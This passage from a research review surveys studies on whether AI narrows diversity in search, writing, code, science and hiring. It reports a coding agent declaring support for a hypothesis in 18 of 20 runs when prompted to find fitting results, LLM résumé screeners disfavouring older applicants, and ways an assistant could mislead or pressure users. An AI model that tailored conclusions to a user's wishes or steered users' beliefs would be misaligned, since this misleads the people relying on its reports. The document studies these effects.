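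Different engines also cite different websites. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) compared the 100 websites that each system used most. Google's AI summaries shared 68 per cent of their top websites with Google's ordinary results, while OpenAI's search model shared only 25 per cent. The population as a whole may draw on more sources than before if some people switch to ChatGPT while others stay with Google, but that gain will disappear if nearly everyone switches to the same engine.

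Counting websites can also miss a change in the kind of source people rely on, because the effective number of websites can stay the same. For medical questions, *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) found that Google's AI summaries cited only 44 per cent of the pages in the top five ordinary results. The summaries drew more on commercial health publishers, while ordinary results drew more on government health services and academic hospitals.

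*The Rise of AI Search* (2026) describes experiments in which people asked for and encountered a narrower range of views with a chatbot than with a page of search results. Views could narrow in this way even where AI answers broaden the topics people read about, as they did at *The Washington Post*. An answer can cite five articles that disagree and still give the reader a single conclusion, and a measure that counts topics or websites would not detect the narrowing.

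## Does generative AI make people's writing and ideas more alike?

In 2024, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser published an experiment on short stories that shaped much of the later research. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) report in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* that story ideas from AI improved the creativity ratings of individual stories in that experiment but made different writers' stories more similar.

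Experiments from 2026 varied the incentives, the models, the stage at which the AI helped and the share of people using it, and similarity didn't always rise. Most of these experiments collected one text per person for each task, so they measured how much texts varied across people but could not show whether one person's writing became more or less varied.

### Measuring how alike texts are

Unlike listeners, who often play the same song, writers almost never produce the same text. If 100 people write 100 different stories, the effective number of stories is 100, even if the plots are nearly identical. Researchers therefore need a score for partial similarity.

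Most of them use text embeddings. An embedding model is a neural network that converts a text into a vector, which is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Texts with related meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, *u* and *v*:

cos(*u*, *v*) = Σ *u*ᵢ*v*ᵢ ÷ (length of *u* × length of *v*)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Suppose three stories have the vectors (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1). The three pairs score 0.8, 0.6 and 0, an average of 0.47. If the third writer follows a chatbot's suggestion and the story's vector becomes (0.6, 0.8), the average rises to 0.79.

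*Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues, 2026) defines diversity as the average of 1 − *k* over randomly drawn pairs of texts, where *k* is the similarity between the two texts. If *k* is 1 for identical choices and 0 for all others, this average is one of Gaballo and Savaglio's scores for revealed diversity. Computing *k* from embeddings extends the score to choices that are partly alike.

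The result depends on which texts the embedding model places close together. Embeddings mix meaning with style, and their individual numbers have no clear interpretation. No embedding model is standard, so Jo and Raghavan chose seven in advance, along with several measures of shared wording, for *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026). Paraphrasing can also move a story's vector without changing the plot. When AI revised its own stories in Li and colleagues' experiment, measured diversity rose slightly, although the AI had mostly reworded and elaborated them.

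Nguyen and colleagues compared their embedding measure with human judgment. Three people sorted ten batches of 20 one-sentence hypotheses into groups that expressed the same or a very similar idea. The embedding measure and the number of groups ranked the batches in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.92. For a simpler measure, the share of distinct two-word phrases, the correlation was only 0.39. So embeddings can track ideas well in short texts, though this check doesn't show that they track the plots of longer stories equally well.

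### Rewarding originality

Participants in many earlier experiments had little reason to stand out, so they may have accepted whatever the AI wrote first. Jo and Raghavan tested the effect of incentives in two randomised trials. In one, 200 people wrote a story of 250 to 350 words, and in the other, 400 people wrote a pitch of 100 to 125 words for a digital camera. Half worked alone, while the other half could chat freely with GPT-5 mini and had to consult it at least once. Within each half, some expected a bonus for originality and others expected one for technical quality.

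The table shows how much AI raised the average cosine similarity between texts, as measured with one popular embedding model. The brackets give 95 per cent margins of error in percentage points.

| | Stories | Pitches |
|---|---|---|
| Increase with the quality bonus | 0.062 | 0.117 |
| Increase with the originality bonus | 0.043 | 0.030 |
| Share of the increase offset by rewarding originality | 30% (± 85) | 74% (± 35) |

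The story trial was too small to show whether the originality bonus helped. The evidence from the pitches is stronger. Among people who used AI, the pitches of those with the originality bonus were more varied when measured with six of the seven embedding models.

The type of bonus may have affected content more than style. On a model designed to capture style, AI increased the similarity of pitches by almost the same amount with the quality bonus (0.202) as with the originality bonus (0.186).

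People with the originality bonus still used the AI but kept less of its wording. Measured by matching three-word sequences, 67 per cent of the median pitch's text came from the AI, compared with 87 per cent with the quality bonus. Most participants in both trials asked the AI for at least one complete draft, and these drafts were much more alike than the finished texts. In the story trial, people who kept little AI text wrote stories about as varied as those of unaided writers. But they chose how much to keep, so they may have been more inventive to begin with.

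Only the most original entries could win the originality bonus, while everyone who met the standard could earn the quality bonus, so competition may explain part of the result. A language model also rated texts written for the originality bonus slightly lower on technical quality.

### Ideas, drafts and polish

Li and colleagues varied which stages of story writing were done by people and which by AI. Each story went through six steps: a plan, a draft, and two rounds of review and revision. For some stories, a different person did each step. For others, GPT-4 Turbo did them all, and for the rest, people did one kind of step and the AI did the others. They analyzed 427 versions of stories, with contributions from 333 people.

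Independent readers rated the all-AI stories 5.10 out of 7 for creativity on average, and the all-human stories 4.35. But the AI stories were less diverse. Diversity, measured as one minus the average similarity, was 0.19 for the AI stories and 0.53 for the human ones. For a prompt about a machine becoming conscious, two separate AI chains produced stories with a researcher who treats the machine as compensation for a lost daughter.

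Giving one role to people raised the diversity of the final stories by very different amounts.

| What people did | Diversity of the final stories |
|---|---|
| Reviewed | 0.214 |
| Wrote the draft | 0.278 |
| Wrote the plan | 0.358 |
| Revised | 0.401 |

Reviewers could only give advice, which the AI seldom followed, whereas revisers made the final changes themselves. More surprisingly, two rounds of AI revision removed about twice as much diversity from the human drafts as from the drafts that followed a human plan, even though the first drafts were similarly varied. Li and colleagues suggest that the AI kept most of the plot elements in a human plan while changing the wording. Stories that people revised had the lowest average creativity rating of the four groups, at 4.54, but the differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

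Writing also converged without AI. Diversity in the all-human chains fell by 0.11 between the draft and the final version. In one chain, the first draft was about a young man asleep on a bench and had little to do with the prompt. The next person turned it into a story about a machine waking up, which readers found more creative.

Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, separated help with ideas from help with wording. They asked 644 people to write metaphors, with short explanations, for experiences such as living in a messy room. About half were native English speakers, and the rest had 34 other first languages between them. One group worked without AI, another received five complete suggestions from GPT-4o for each metaphor, and a third invented their own metaphors and received suggestions only for the explanations.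 The table shows the average similarity between each metaphor and the average vector of the others on the same topic.

| | No AI | AI suggests metaphors | AI suggests explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 0.421 | 0.457 | 0.426 |
| Non-native speakers | 0.398 | 0.451 | 0.409 |

Dong and Yakura found that people's metaphors became more alike when an AI suggested them. They detected no such increase when the AI helped only with explanations. But when they compared the metaphors and explanations together, both kinds of help increased similarity, so even people who chose their own metaphors expressed their ideas in more similar ways.

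Without AI, non-native speakers wrote more varied metaphors than native speakers did. With AI-suggested metaphors, the gap shrank from 0.024 to 0.006, but the test of whether AI had changed it was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.28). These data don't fully support Dong and Yakura's conclusion that the suggestions erased the non-native speakers' advantage.

Individuals also had a reason to use AI suggestions. On a 100-point scale, the suggestions raised native speakers' ratings for novelty and surprise by almost 5 points, and both groups' ratings for aptness and explanation by 3 to 4 points. The gains in novelty and surprise were mainly among the weakest metaphors. These ratings don't show whether such gains make up for lost variety.

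Nguyen and colleagues' results seem to contradict the finding about AI-suggested ideas. In their experiments, people who took ideas from an AI but wrote the text themselves produced hypotheses that were about as varied as those of unaided people. But the AI's ideas were phrases of three to five words that people had to develop, whereas participants in the metaphor experiment could submit one of the AI's finished metaphors. Variety may depend more on how much a person has left to do than on whether the AI's contribution counts as an idea.

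### When more people use the same AI

We can learn little about a society in which a third of people use AI from a laboratory group in which everyone does. Nguyen and colleagues therefore studied how diversity changes with the share of people who use AI. More than 2,000 people wrote either hypotheses to explain odd observations or very short stories containing three given words. The researchers collected about 50 texts for each task and each way of working with AI.

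One task was to explain why the stars might be disappearing one by one. People suggested a massive cloud, aliens draining the stars' energy, and an artist erasing an illusion. Three answers from a single model all involved dark matter spreading across the galaxy.

Suppose a share *x* of the population uses AI. Two randomly chosen texts both come from unaided people with probability (1 − *x*)², both from AI users with probability *x*², and one from each group with probability 2*x*(1 − *x*). If *D*ₕ, *D*ₐ and *D*ₘ are the average differences within these three kinds of pair, in that order, the diversity of the whole population is

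D(x) = (1 − *x*)² *D*ₕ + *x*² *D*ₐ + 2*x*(1 − *x*) *D*ₘ

Diversity can therefore rise before it falls. This happens, for example, when *D*ₕ is 0.6, *D*ₐ is 0.3 and *D*ₘ is 0.7, which means that AI users write like one another but unlike everyone else.

| Share of people using AI | Diversity |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.60 |
| 25% | 0.62 |
| 50% | 0.58 |
| 100% | 0.30 |

In this example, a survey taken when a quarter of people used AI would find slightly more variety than before, even though universal use would halve it. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, several diversity curves also peaked at partial adoption, but when all adopters used the same model in a simple way, diversity generally fell as adoption rose.

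The researchers produced those curves by mixing texts from people they had assigned to use AI with texts from people they had assigned to work alone. People who choose to use AI may be different, so the researchers also ran a version in which participants could accept or decline help. Half accepted ready-made hypotheses from the AI. Diversity was 84 per cent of the level for unaided people, close to the 83 per cent the formula predicted.

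### Can a mixture of models replace varied people?

People using the same model is only part of the problem if different models also give similar answers. In the experiment with human sorters, Nguyen and colleagues compared GPT-5.4 with a mixture of ten other models. They also told the ten models to adopt personas, such as a crime-novel enthusiast from Washington.

| Source of the 20 hypotheses | Groups of distinct ideas |
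|---|---|
| People alone | 7.5 |
| One model alone | 1.8 |
| Ten models with personas | 7.2 |
| People using ideas from one model | 7.7 |
| People using ideas from the ten models | 8.5 |

The mixture came close to matching people. In a separate analysis of texts written entirely by AI, both the personas and the extra models increased diversity. Designers could use these methods, but assistants don't normally adopt a randomly chosen persona for each user, so the result doesn't show what happens when millions of people use the same chatbot.

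Dong and Yakura found that every set of metaphors written by simulated people was more uniform than every set written by real people, even those who received AI suggestions. To simulate the participants, they used three models separately, giving them personas based on each participant's age, education, first language, politics and other characteristics. Having some personas write in their native languages before translating into English made the metaphors more varied, but the most varied simulated set still had an average similarity of 0.528, compared with 0.457 for people who received AI suggestions.

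The researchers also raised the models' temperature, a setting that controls how randomly they choose words. At the highest setting, GPT-4o mini's metaphors became much more varied, but about one word in seven was gibberish.

The two results are compatible. Dong and Yakura never pooled answers from different models, and a list of demographic facts may change a model's answer less than a persona with a distinctive interest does. The tasks also differed. The experiments suggest that variety among AI texts depends heavily on how people set up the models, and that copying a population's demographics is not enough.

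### Similar code, different strategies

Outside the laboratory, texts can become more alike in wording while their ideas stay different. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) cites evidence that writing style has become less varied across social media, news and scientific papers since ChatGPT's release, though a narrower style doesn't mean scientists study fewer topics. Form and substance are easier to separate in computer code, because two programs can use the same variable names but different methods, or the reverse.

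Burtch analysed 61,565 programs that 28,926 people published for 285 competitions on Kaggle, a website where contestants build machine-learning models to solve a set problem. The programs date from 2019 to mid-2026. Everyone in a competition works on the same problem, so differences between their programs mostly reflect their own choices.

The title refers to the choice of a "seed", a number that programmers often set in programs that use random numbers so that someone else can reproduce the results. They usually regard the exact value as unimportant, and many choose 42, a joke from Douglas Adams's novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, about 42 per cent of the programs that set a seed used this number. By May 2026, 91.9 per cent did. The share grew by about 0.3 percentage points a month before ChatGPT and about 1.2 points a month afterwards.

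To look beyond seeds, Burtch removed the comments, masked the seed values and represented each program in two ways. The first captures syntax, the literal form of the code, by recording individual terms and pairs of neighbouring terms and giving more weight to rare ones. The second captures the approach, using an embedding from a model trained to find code that does similar things.

As a check, Burtch built 25 test programs by combining five machine-learning methods with five ways of naming variables. The table gives the average distance between pairs.

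| Pair of programs | Distance in syntax | Distance in approach |
|---|---|---|
| Same method, different names | 0.75 | 0.03 |
| Different methods, same names | 0.10 | 0.27 |

The two representations separated form from substance, at least in these simple cases. Burtch then used each one to calculate the average distance between contestants' programs in a competition. Burtch also identified the independent directions in which the programs varied and the share of the variation along each. Applying the effective-number formula to those shares gives an effective number of directions.

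| Monthly change in trend after ChatGPT | Syntax | Approach |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance | −0.0017 | −0.0007 (not significant) |
| Effective number of directions | −0.160 | +0.044 (not significant) |

The change in syntax would reduce average distance by about 0.07 over three and a half years, from a starting level of 0.78. The syntax of people who had competed before ChatGPT also converged, so new contestants who relied on AI do not explain the change. The convergence was strongest in variable names, software libraries and routine functions, such as loading data or drawing charts. The choice of machine-learning algorithms showed no such trend.

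Burtch attributes this to what people delegate. A contestant may tell an AI assistant which algorithm to use without mentioning variable names or a random seed. The assistant fills in those details with common defaults, so they become more alike across contestants, while the choices people make themselves stay varied.

The evidence that strategies have stayed varied is weaker than the evidence that syntax has converged. The 95 per cent interval for the change in average distance between approaches runs from −0.0021 to +0.0006 a month, so approaches could have converged as fast as syntax did. The effective number of directions is better evidence that strategies have stayed varied, because its interval excludes any decline faster than 0.019 a month.

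A comparison between competitions does suggest some narrowing of approach. Burtch trained software to recognise AI-written comments and used it to estimate the share of AI-assisted programs in each competition. Where that share was 10 percentage points higher, the average distance between programs was 0.017 lower for syntax and 0.009 lower for approach. Both differences were statistically significant. The comparison is observational, so competitions with more AI use may have differed in other ways, but the result is hard to explain if AI had no effect on approach.

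### After the AI is withdrawn

If people become more alike only because they copy an AI's suggestions, the similarity should disappear when they write without it, but some should remain if they have absorbed its ideas or habits. Nguyen and colleagues cite one paper that found lasting similarity, *Creative Scar without Generative AI* by Yiyong Zhou and colleagues (2026).

The other experiments don't settle the question. Jo and Raghavan observed each person in a single session and found that people with more experience of writing with AI kept more of its text, but this could be because people who like AI's writing use it more. Dong and Yakura describe the higher ratings from AI suggestions as "borrowed rather than owned" because the gains were smaller among people who had to invent their own metaphors. But this compares different people, none of whom had lost access to an AI.

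A convincing test would randomly give some people an AI assistant for several months, withdraw it, and compare their unaided writing with that of people who never had it. It would need to run long enough to show whether any increase in similarity faded.

### Why the results differ

Delegation can also explain results other than the Kaggle data. The metaphors stayed varied when people invented them, but the explanations converged when the AI supplied the wording. The originality bonus seems to have made pitches more varied partly because people did more of the writing themselves. When the AI makes a choice, the variety of the resulting texts depends on how varied its answers are, which would explain why mixing models and personas had such a large effect on unedited texts.

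The evidence is stronger for some of these factors than for others. Jo and Raghavan randomised incentives within the same task, so the result for pitches shows that incentives can matter. The metaphor and Kaggle studies each compared wording with ideas or methods in the same work, and in both the wording converged more clearly. That difference can't be the whole explanation, because people's metaphors themselves became more alike when an AI suggested them.

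The effect of the task is harder to isolate. When quality earned the bonus, AI increased similarity more for camera pitches than for stories, but the two trials also differed in length, time limits and participants. Kaggle contests involve a different kind of work, but they also have prizes, public rankings and an objective score. Contestants may have kept their strategies varied because they wanted to win, rather than because AI is less likely to make code more alike.

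Burtch expects more convergence where people have no reason to specify a method. A developer who only wants a bug fixed may not care how the assistant fixes it, and someone who thinks the assistant knows better may let it choose the whole strategy. In those cases, the model's defaults would determine the approach as well as the variable names.

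## Is AI narrowing what scientists study and which jobs people can get?

Scientists mostly choose their own topics, so AI can narrow the range of research by changing which topics they find worth studying. Screening software can limit the jobs open to applicants, because applicants depend on what employers offer them.

### The topics of AI-assisted research

Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, analysed 41.3 million papers published between 1980 and 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They left out computer science and mathematics, where most papers that develop AI methods appear.

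The researchers trained BERT, an early language model, to recognise from titles and abstracts which papers used AI. As a check, three experts independently labelled each of 1,320 papers. The model scored 0.875 against their labels, on a scale where 1 means it found every AI paper and flagged no others. It identified 310,957 AI papers, or 0.75 per cent of the total. Common methods in these papers included support vector machines, which sort data into classes, and neural networks for analysing images. The results therefore mostly concern software that finds patterns in data, not chatbots.

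Hao and colleagues found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received nearly five times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it took an average of 7.3 years to lead their first project, compared with 8.7 years for others. The advantage in papers and citations remained when the researchers compared people with similar early careers, though the AI users may still have had more ambition or better-funded laboratories. Teams that used AI averaged 1.99 junior members, compared with 2.89 for other teams. AI could therefore improve the prospects of junior scientists who join a team, but leave fewer positions for them.

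To compare topics, the researchers embedded each paper's title and abstract as a vector of 768 numbers. They then calculated the *knowledge extent* of a batch of papers. If *p*ᵢ is the vector of paper *i* and *c* is the average of all the vectors in the batch,

KE = max ‖*p*ᵢ − *c*‖, taken over every paper *i* in the batch

Knowledge extent is the distance from the centre of a batch of papers to the most distant paper in it. Larger batches tend to include papers farther from the centre, so the researchers drew equal batches of 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 others at random from each discipline, and repeated this 1,000 times. The median knowledge extent was 4.63 per cent smaller for AI papers. It was smaller in all six disciplines and in more than 70 per cent of about 200 subfields.

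Knowledge extent depends only on the most distant paper in a batch. Suppose five papers lie along a line at 0, 1, 5, 9 and 10, and another five at 0, 5, 5, 5 and 10. Both batches have a knowledge extent of 5, although three papers in the second are on the same topic. Hao and colleagues therefore also measured entropy, which was lower for AI papers too.

Their other main result is that *follow-on engagement*, or how often papers that cite the same earlier work also cite one another, was 22 per cent lower for AI research. If five papers cite a study, there are ten pairs among them, and if three of those pairs are linked by a citation, engagement is 30 per cent. Hao and colleagues interpret the lower figure as a sign of "lonely crowds", in which many people work on a popular topic without building on one another's results. But the papers that cited a typical AI study also covered a slightly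 wider range of topics than those that cited other studies. This may be because many AI papers offer methods that people in distant fields borrow, and a geologist and a cancer researcher who use the same software have little reason to cite each other.

### Did anyone change topic?

AI papers can cover fewer topics than other papers even if AI hasn't narrowed the field. Imagine 100 scientists spread evenly over ten topics, two of which have large data sets. In one scenario, the 20 scientists already working on those two topics start using AI and nobody changes topic. In another, those 20 start using AI, and half of the other 80 move to the same two topics and use it too.

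| | Before AI | Nobody moves | Half of the others move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists on each data-rich topic | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Scientists on each other topic | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Topics covered by AI papers | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Effective number of topics in the field | 10 | 10 | 6.8 |

AI papers cover two topics in both scenarios, but the collective range falls only in the second. Hao and colleagues compared AI papers with other papers, so their main result fits either scenario. They also found that AI use was more common where data were abundant and had almost no relation to a topic's funding priority or earlier impact, which fits both scenarios too. They acknowledge that they cannot fully identify cause and effect, yet they write in the abstract that AI adoption "shrinks" the range of topics by 4.63 per cent, a stronger claim than the comparison supports.

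A University of Chicago summary of the research suggests rewarding work in data-poor areas. This would help if AI is drawing people away from those areas, but it is less needed if those areas are just slower to adopt AI.

AI papers are also too rare to have narrowed whole fields much by being similar to one another. Suppose the 0.75 per cent of papers that used AI were all identical, but differed from other papers as much as those other papers differ from one another. The average difference between two randomly chosen papers would then fall by less than 0.01 per cent, according to the formula Nguyen and colleagues used for mixed populations. The effect could already be larger if AI has influenced what other scientists study, and it could grow because the share of papers using AI has risen more than tenfold in every discipline since 1980.

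*When AI Meets Science* (2026) found a similar pattern using different measures. AI-based papers were generally more concentrated in a field's five largest topics and had lower entropy. But this again compares AI papers with the rest. A better test would follow scientists before and after they adopted AI and compare them with similar scientists who did not.

### Topics since ChatGPT

*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured topic diversity across whole disciplines, which is closer to collective range. The study used the full text of about 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025 and calculated how much pairs of papers differed in the scientific terms they used. Its measure, the Jensen–Shannon distance, is 0 when two papers use the same terms in the same proportions and 1 when they share no terms.

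Diversity stayed almost flat in physics and mathematics. In computer science it fell steadily from 2015, well before ChatGPT, and the decline seems to have slowed slightly since 2021. Bekkerman and colleagues attribute the fall to the field's growing focus on deep learning and generative AI. AI may therefore have narrowed computer science more because researchers study it than because they use it as a tool.

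In the health and life sciences, diversity appeared to fall faster after 2022, but as with the Kaggle programs, the papers' form had converged more clearly than their content. Much of the apparent decline came from standard passages about licences, open data and authors' contributions, which journals had made more uniform. When the researchers removed 105 such stock terms, the trend became much closer to those in physics and mathematics.

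This doesn't rule out narrowing within specialities. Two randomly chosen papers share few terms, so the distance between them is nearly always close to 1. The average could therefore easily miss a modest shift among, say, researchers who study the same disease.

Individual scientists may have broadened their range. *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (2026) found that scientists, most of them biomedical, worked across more fields after 2022 and had collaborators from more varied backgrounds. The increase in range was largest in engineering and related fields. This is a before-and-after comparison, so changes other than AI may have contributed. Scientists' collective range could still have narrowed if they all expanded into the same few fields.

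### When AI agents do the analysis

The data used by Hao and colleagues and by Bekkerman and colleagues end in 2025, before AI systems produced large amounts of research themselves. If AI agents do more of the research, the variety of methods in science will depend partly on how much agents differ from one another and from one run to the next.

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, tested this by asking two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Earlier, 73 teams of human researchers had studied the same question using identical data, and their estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. Each agent did the task 20 times, with no memory of earlier runs. Each time, it designed the analysis, wrote and ran the code, and stated a conclusion. The researchers compared the agents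 with 20 of the human teams, chosen at random.

They coded each statistical model by 174 possible choices, such as which countries to include. The overlap between two models is the number of choices they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. If each model has four choices and the two share three, the overlap is 3/5, or 0.6.

| | Human teams | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
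| Statistical models run | 342 | 1,058 | 359 |
| Median overlap between two models | about 0.45 | about 0.45 | 0.70 |
| Largest set of identical models | 3 | 18 | 17 |
| Teams or runs that included Eastern Europe | 25% | 10% | 5% |

Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that Codex matched the human teams' methodological diversity and Claude Code exceeded it. Their conclusion holds for the number of models, but Codex's models were much more alike than the human teams', and Claude Code's were only about as varied as the human teams'. The two agents also resembled each other more than either resembled the human teams. They did broaden the analysis in some respects. For example, 90 per cent of Claude Code's plans included repeating the analysis with each country left out in turn, which none of the human teams' plans mentioned.

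The overlap figures pool the models from all of an agent's runs, so they don't separate variety within a run from variety across runs. If every run tried the same set of 50 different models, the pool would look varied, but a second run would add nothing to the first.

The agents usually reached the same conclusion as the human teams, few of which found support for the hypothesis. But when prompted for the results that best fitted the hypothesis, Claude Code declared support in 18 of 20 runs, up from 2. The share of its estimates that were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicts, rose only from 19 to 26 per cent. Codex declared support in 5 runs, up from 3. So an agent can use varied methods and still give nearly everyone the same answer if they all prompt it the same way. The experiment doesn't show whether agents would narrow the questions scientists ask, because the researchers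 supplied the question.

### Ten employers with one score

*Algorithmic monoculture* occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) formalised the idea using hiring as an example.

Suppose 10,000 people each apply to the same ten employers, and every employer rejects half of them. If the employers decide independently, the chance that all ten reject the same person is 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand, so about 10 people are rejected everywhere. If all ten employers use the same score, they reject the same 5,000 people.

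| | Independent decisions | One shared score |
|---|---|---|
| People whom all ten employers reject | about 10 | 5,000 |
| People whom all ten employers accept | about 10 | 5,000 |
| Average acceptances per person | 5 | 5 |

Detecting the difference requires following the same applicants across employers, because each employer's own records show half its applicants rejected either way.

Employers can also lose from monoculture. According to *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that firms sharing an algorithm may hire weaker applicants than firms using independent methods, even when each independent method is less accurate. If one employer misses a good applicant, a second can catch the mistake by assessing the applicant independently, but not by using the same score.

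In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) introduced the term *outcome homogenisation* for the extent to which the same people or groups receive bad outcomes from every decision-maker. They proposed that systems sharing components, such as training data, would produce more of it. In tests on standard fairness data sets, sharing training data reliably increased homogenisation, generally more for individuals than for groups. Results were mixed for systems built on the same general-purpose AI model, and depended on how developers had adapted the model to the task.

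### Real applicants and a shared vendor

Unlike those tests, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) covers people looking for work. It uses records from pymetrics, a company that screened applicants for 156 employers. The data cover about 3.4 million people and 4.2 million applications between December 2018 and December 2022. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as risk-taking and processing speed, and a separate algorithm for each type of position compared their play with that of at least 50 current employees. The software did not use language models. The company reused a person's game results for 330 days, so one bad session could affect every application they made in that period.

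The algorithms recommended against 41.8 per cent of applications on average. If every position had rejected people independently at that rate, about 3 per cent of those who applied to four positions would have received no recommendations, but 10 per cent received none. Bommasani and colleagues made a more careful comparison using each position's own rejection rate, and still found more people with no recommendations than independent decisions would produce. Of the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions, 4 per cent received none, which is only about 20 people.

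For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which 108 large American companies received about 83,000 fictitious applications. The share of applicants whom every company rejected was close to what independent decisions would produce. The researchers suggest that the excess in the pymetrics data may be distinctive of centralised algorithmic screening. But the fictitious applicants were designed to be equally appealing. Real applicants differ in how well they suit the jobs they apply for, so employers would tend to reject the same weak candidates even if they shared no software. The researchers had no independent measure of applicants' quality, so they could not separate this tendency from the effect of the shared vendor.

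However, they could find out what would have happened if people had applied elsewhere, which records of choices almost never show. They had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 of its algorithms. Every applicant passed at least 52 of them, so everyone still had options at this stage. But people apply to only a few positions, so the researchers simulated people applying to positions connected to their own through shared applicants. Applicants needed 25 applications to bring their chance of receiving no recommendation below 0.1 per cent, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

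The records also show that an average can hide narrowing for one group. American regulators may investigate a job if one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate and the gap is statistically significant. Across all positions, the algorithms recommended 52.5 per cent of Black applicants and 58.3 per cent of white applicants, a ratio well above four-fifths. But when Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, 10.6 per cent of the positions with enough data failed the test for Black applicants, and 30.7 per cent of Black applicants had applied to at least one position that failed.

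### Language models that screen applicants

Employers could try to avoid monoculture by using language models from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this would help by having 20 models rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions. It then simulated employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job.

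If 20 employers made decisions independently, only 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview. If they all used the same model, 75 per cent would get none. When they used a mixture of models, the figure was about 20 per cent, because the models still agreed far more than independent judges would. Some agreement is desirable, since some applicants were unsuited to the job. But judged against human ratings, the models also made similar mistakes, and the mistakes of more accurate models were more alike, so better models may not make employers' decisions more independent.

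Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, investigated where the agreement comes from. They tested two versions of ten models from different companies: the base model, which has only learned to predict text, and the post-trained model, which was trained further to make it useful. Each model chose between two fictitious candidates for a job in one of 76 occupations. They varied one candidate's name and graduation date to signal race, gender and age, and counted that candidate as excluded if at least nine of the ten models usually preferred the other.

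The exclusion rate was 5.6 per cent with the base models and 17.3 per cent with the post-trained ones. If each model had chosen between the two candidates independently and at random, the rate would have been about 1 per cent. Most of the increase seems to have come from the models agreeing more about qualifications. Skills, job titles and degrees explained 16.5 per cent of the variation in post-trained models' choices, up from 9.3 per cent in base models. But eight of the ten models also became less favourable to older applicants after post-training. With the post-trained models, the exclusion rate averaged 20.1 per cent for candidates over 45 and 14.5 per cent for those under 35.

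These percentages do not show how many people would be shut out of work, because all ten models compared each candidate with the same single rival, and one of the two had to lose. Ten perfect judges would reject everyone paired with a better candidate, even though many of those people would beat someone else. The difference between age groups is more informative, because the researchers changed only the demographic signals, not the qualifications.

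### Fewer jobs, or fewer offers?

Monoculture does not necessarily leave more people unemployed. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, point out that if the number of jobs is fixed, so is the number of people left without one. Suppose three people apply for two jobs. If both employers use the same ranking, they hire the top two candidates. If they use different rankings, one person is still left without a job, and it can be someone who came second on both employers' lists. When all rankings are equally likely, each applicant has a one in three chance of being left without a job in either case.

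In the example of the ten employers, the 5,000 people with ten acceptances can each take only one job, so employers with unfilled posts would have to go further down the list. However, Hedden and Raghavan allow that if employers all pursue the same candidates, some searches might fail and leave posts empty.

A count of people in work does not measure how many options they had. Someone who chose from ten offers, with different cities, employers and working hours, counts the same as someone who had only one. Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each employer had one post and each applicant could take one job. Successful applicants got jobs they liked better, on average, when all the employers used the same model, because the same people received many of the offers and could choose among them. That average covers only applicants who found work, so it does not show what happened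 to lower-ranked applicants.

*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring market it models. However, total welfare can stay high even as choice becomes concentrated among the applicants the shared score favours.

Sending more applications also helps less when employers share a model. In Kim and colleagues' simulation, when employers ranked applicants at random, people who sent 30 applications were about seven times as likely to find a job as people who sent one. When employers shared a model, they were only about twice as likely. This helps people who lack the time to apply widely, but people whom the model ranks low can do less to improve their chances.

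Hedden and Raghavan find the case against monoculture stronger when it concerns what employers learn. A single algorithm tends to favour familiar kinds of applicant over those whose performance is harder to predict. If no employer hires the unfamiliar kind, nobody finds out how well they would have done, so the next version of the algorithm has no evidence to correct any mistakes. Combining many different algorithms into one shared score could preserve much of the benefit of independent judgments, but Hedden and Raghavan doubt whether this is practical.

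## Do people who rely on AI assistants still make their own choices?

An AI assistant affects what people do with the options they have, whereas screening software limits what employers offer them. An assistant can advise on a decision, write the message that carries it out, or make a purchase itself. To study how much people still choose for themselves, researchers have analysed real conversations, tested assistants with invented requests, and interviewed regular users. They have also run experiments on shopping agents in simulated shops.

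### What conversations with Claude reveal

*Who's in Charge?* treats people as disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs about it are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. In its example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince them that the forest is only scrubland. It might pressure them into putting jobs before wildlife when those aren't really their priorities. Or it might write a public comment for them that misstates their position.

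This definition concerns how people choose, not how many options they have. A prisoner who understands their situation and acts on their own values counts as empowered. Someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars because they have GPS doesn't count as disempowered, and following someone else's advice isn't disempowering in itself.

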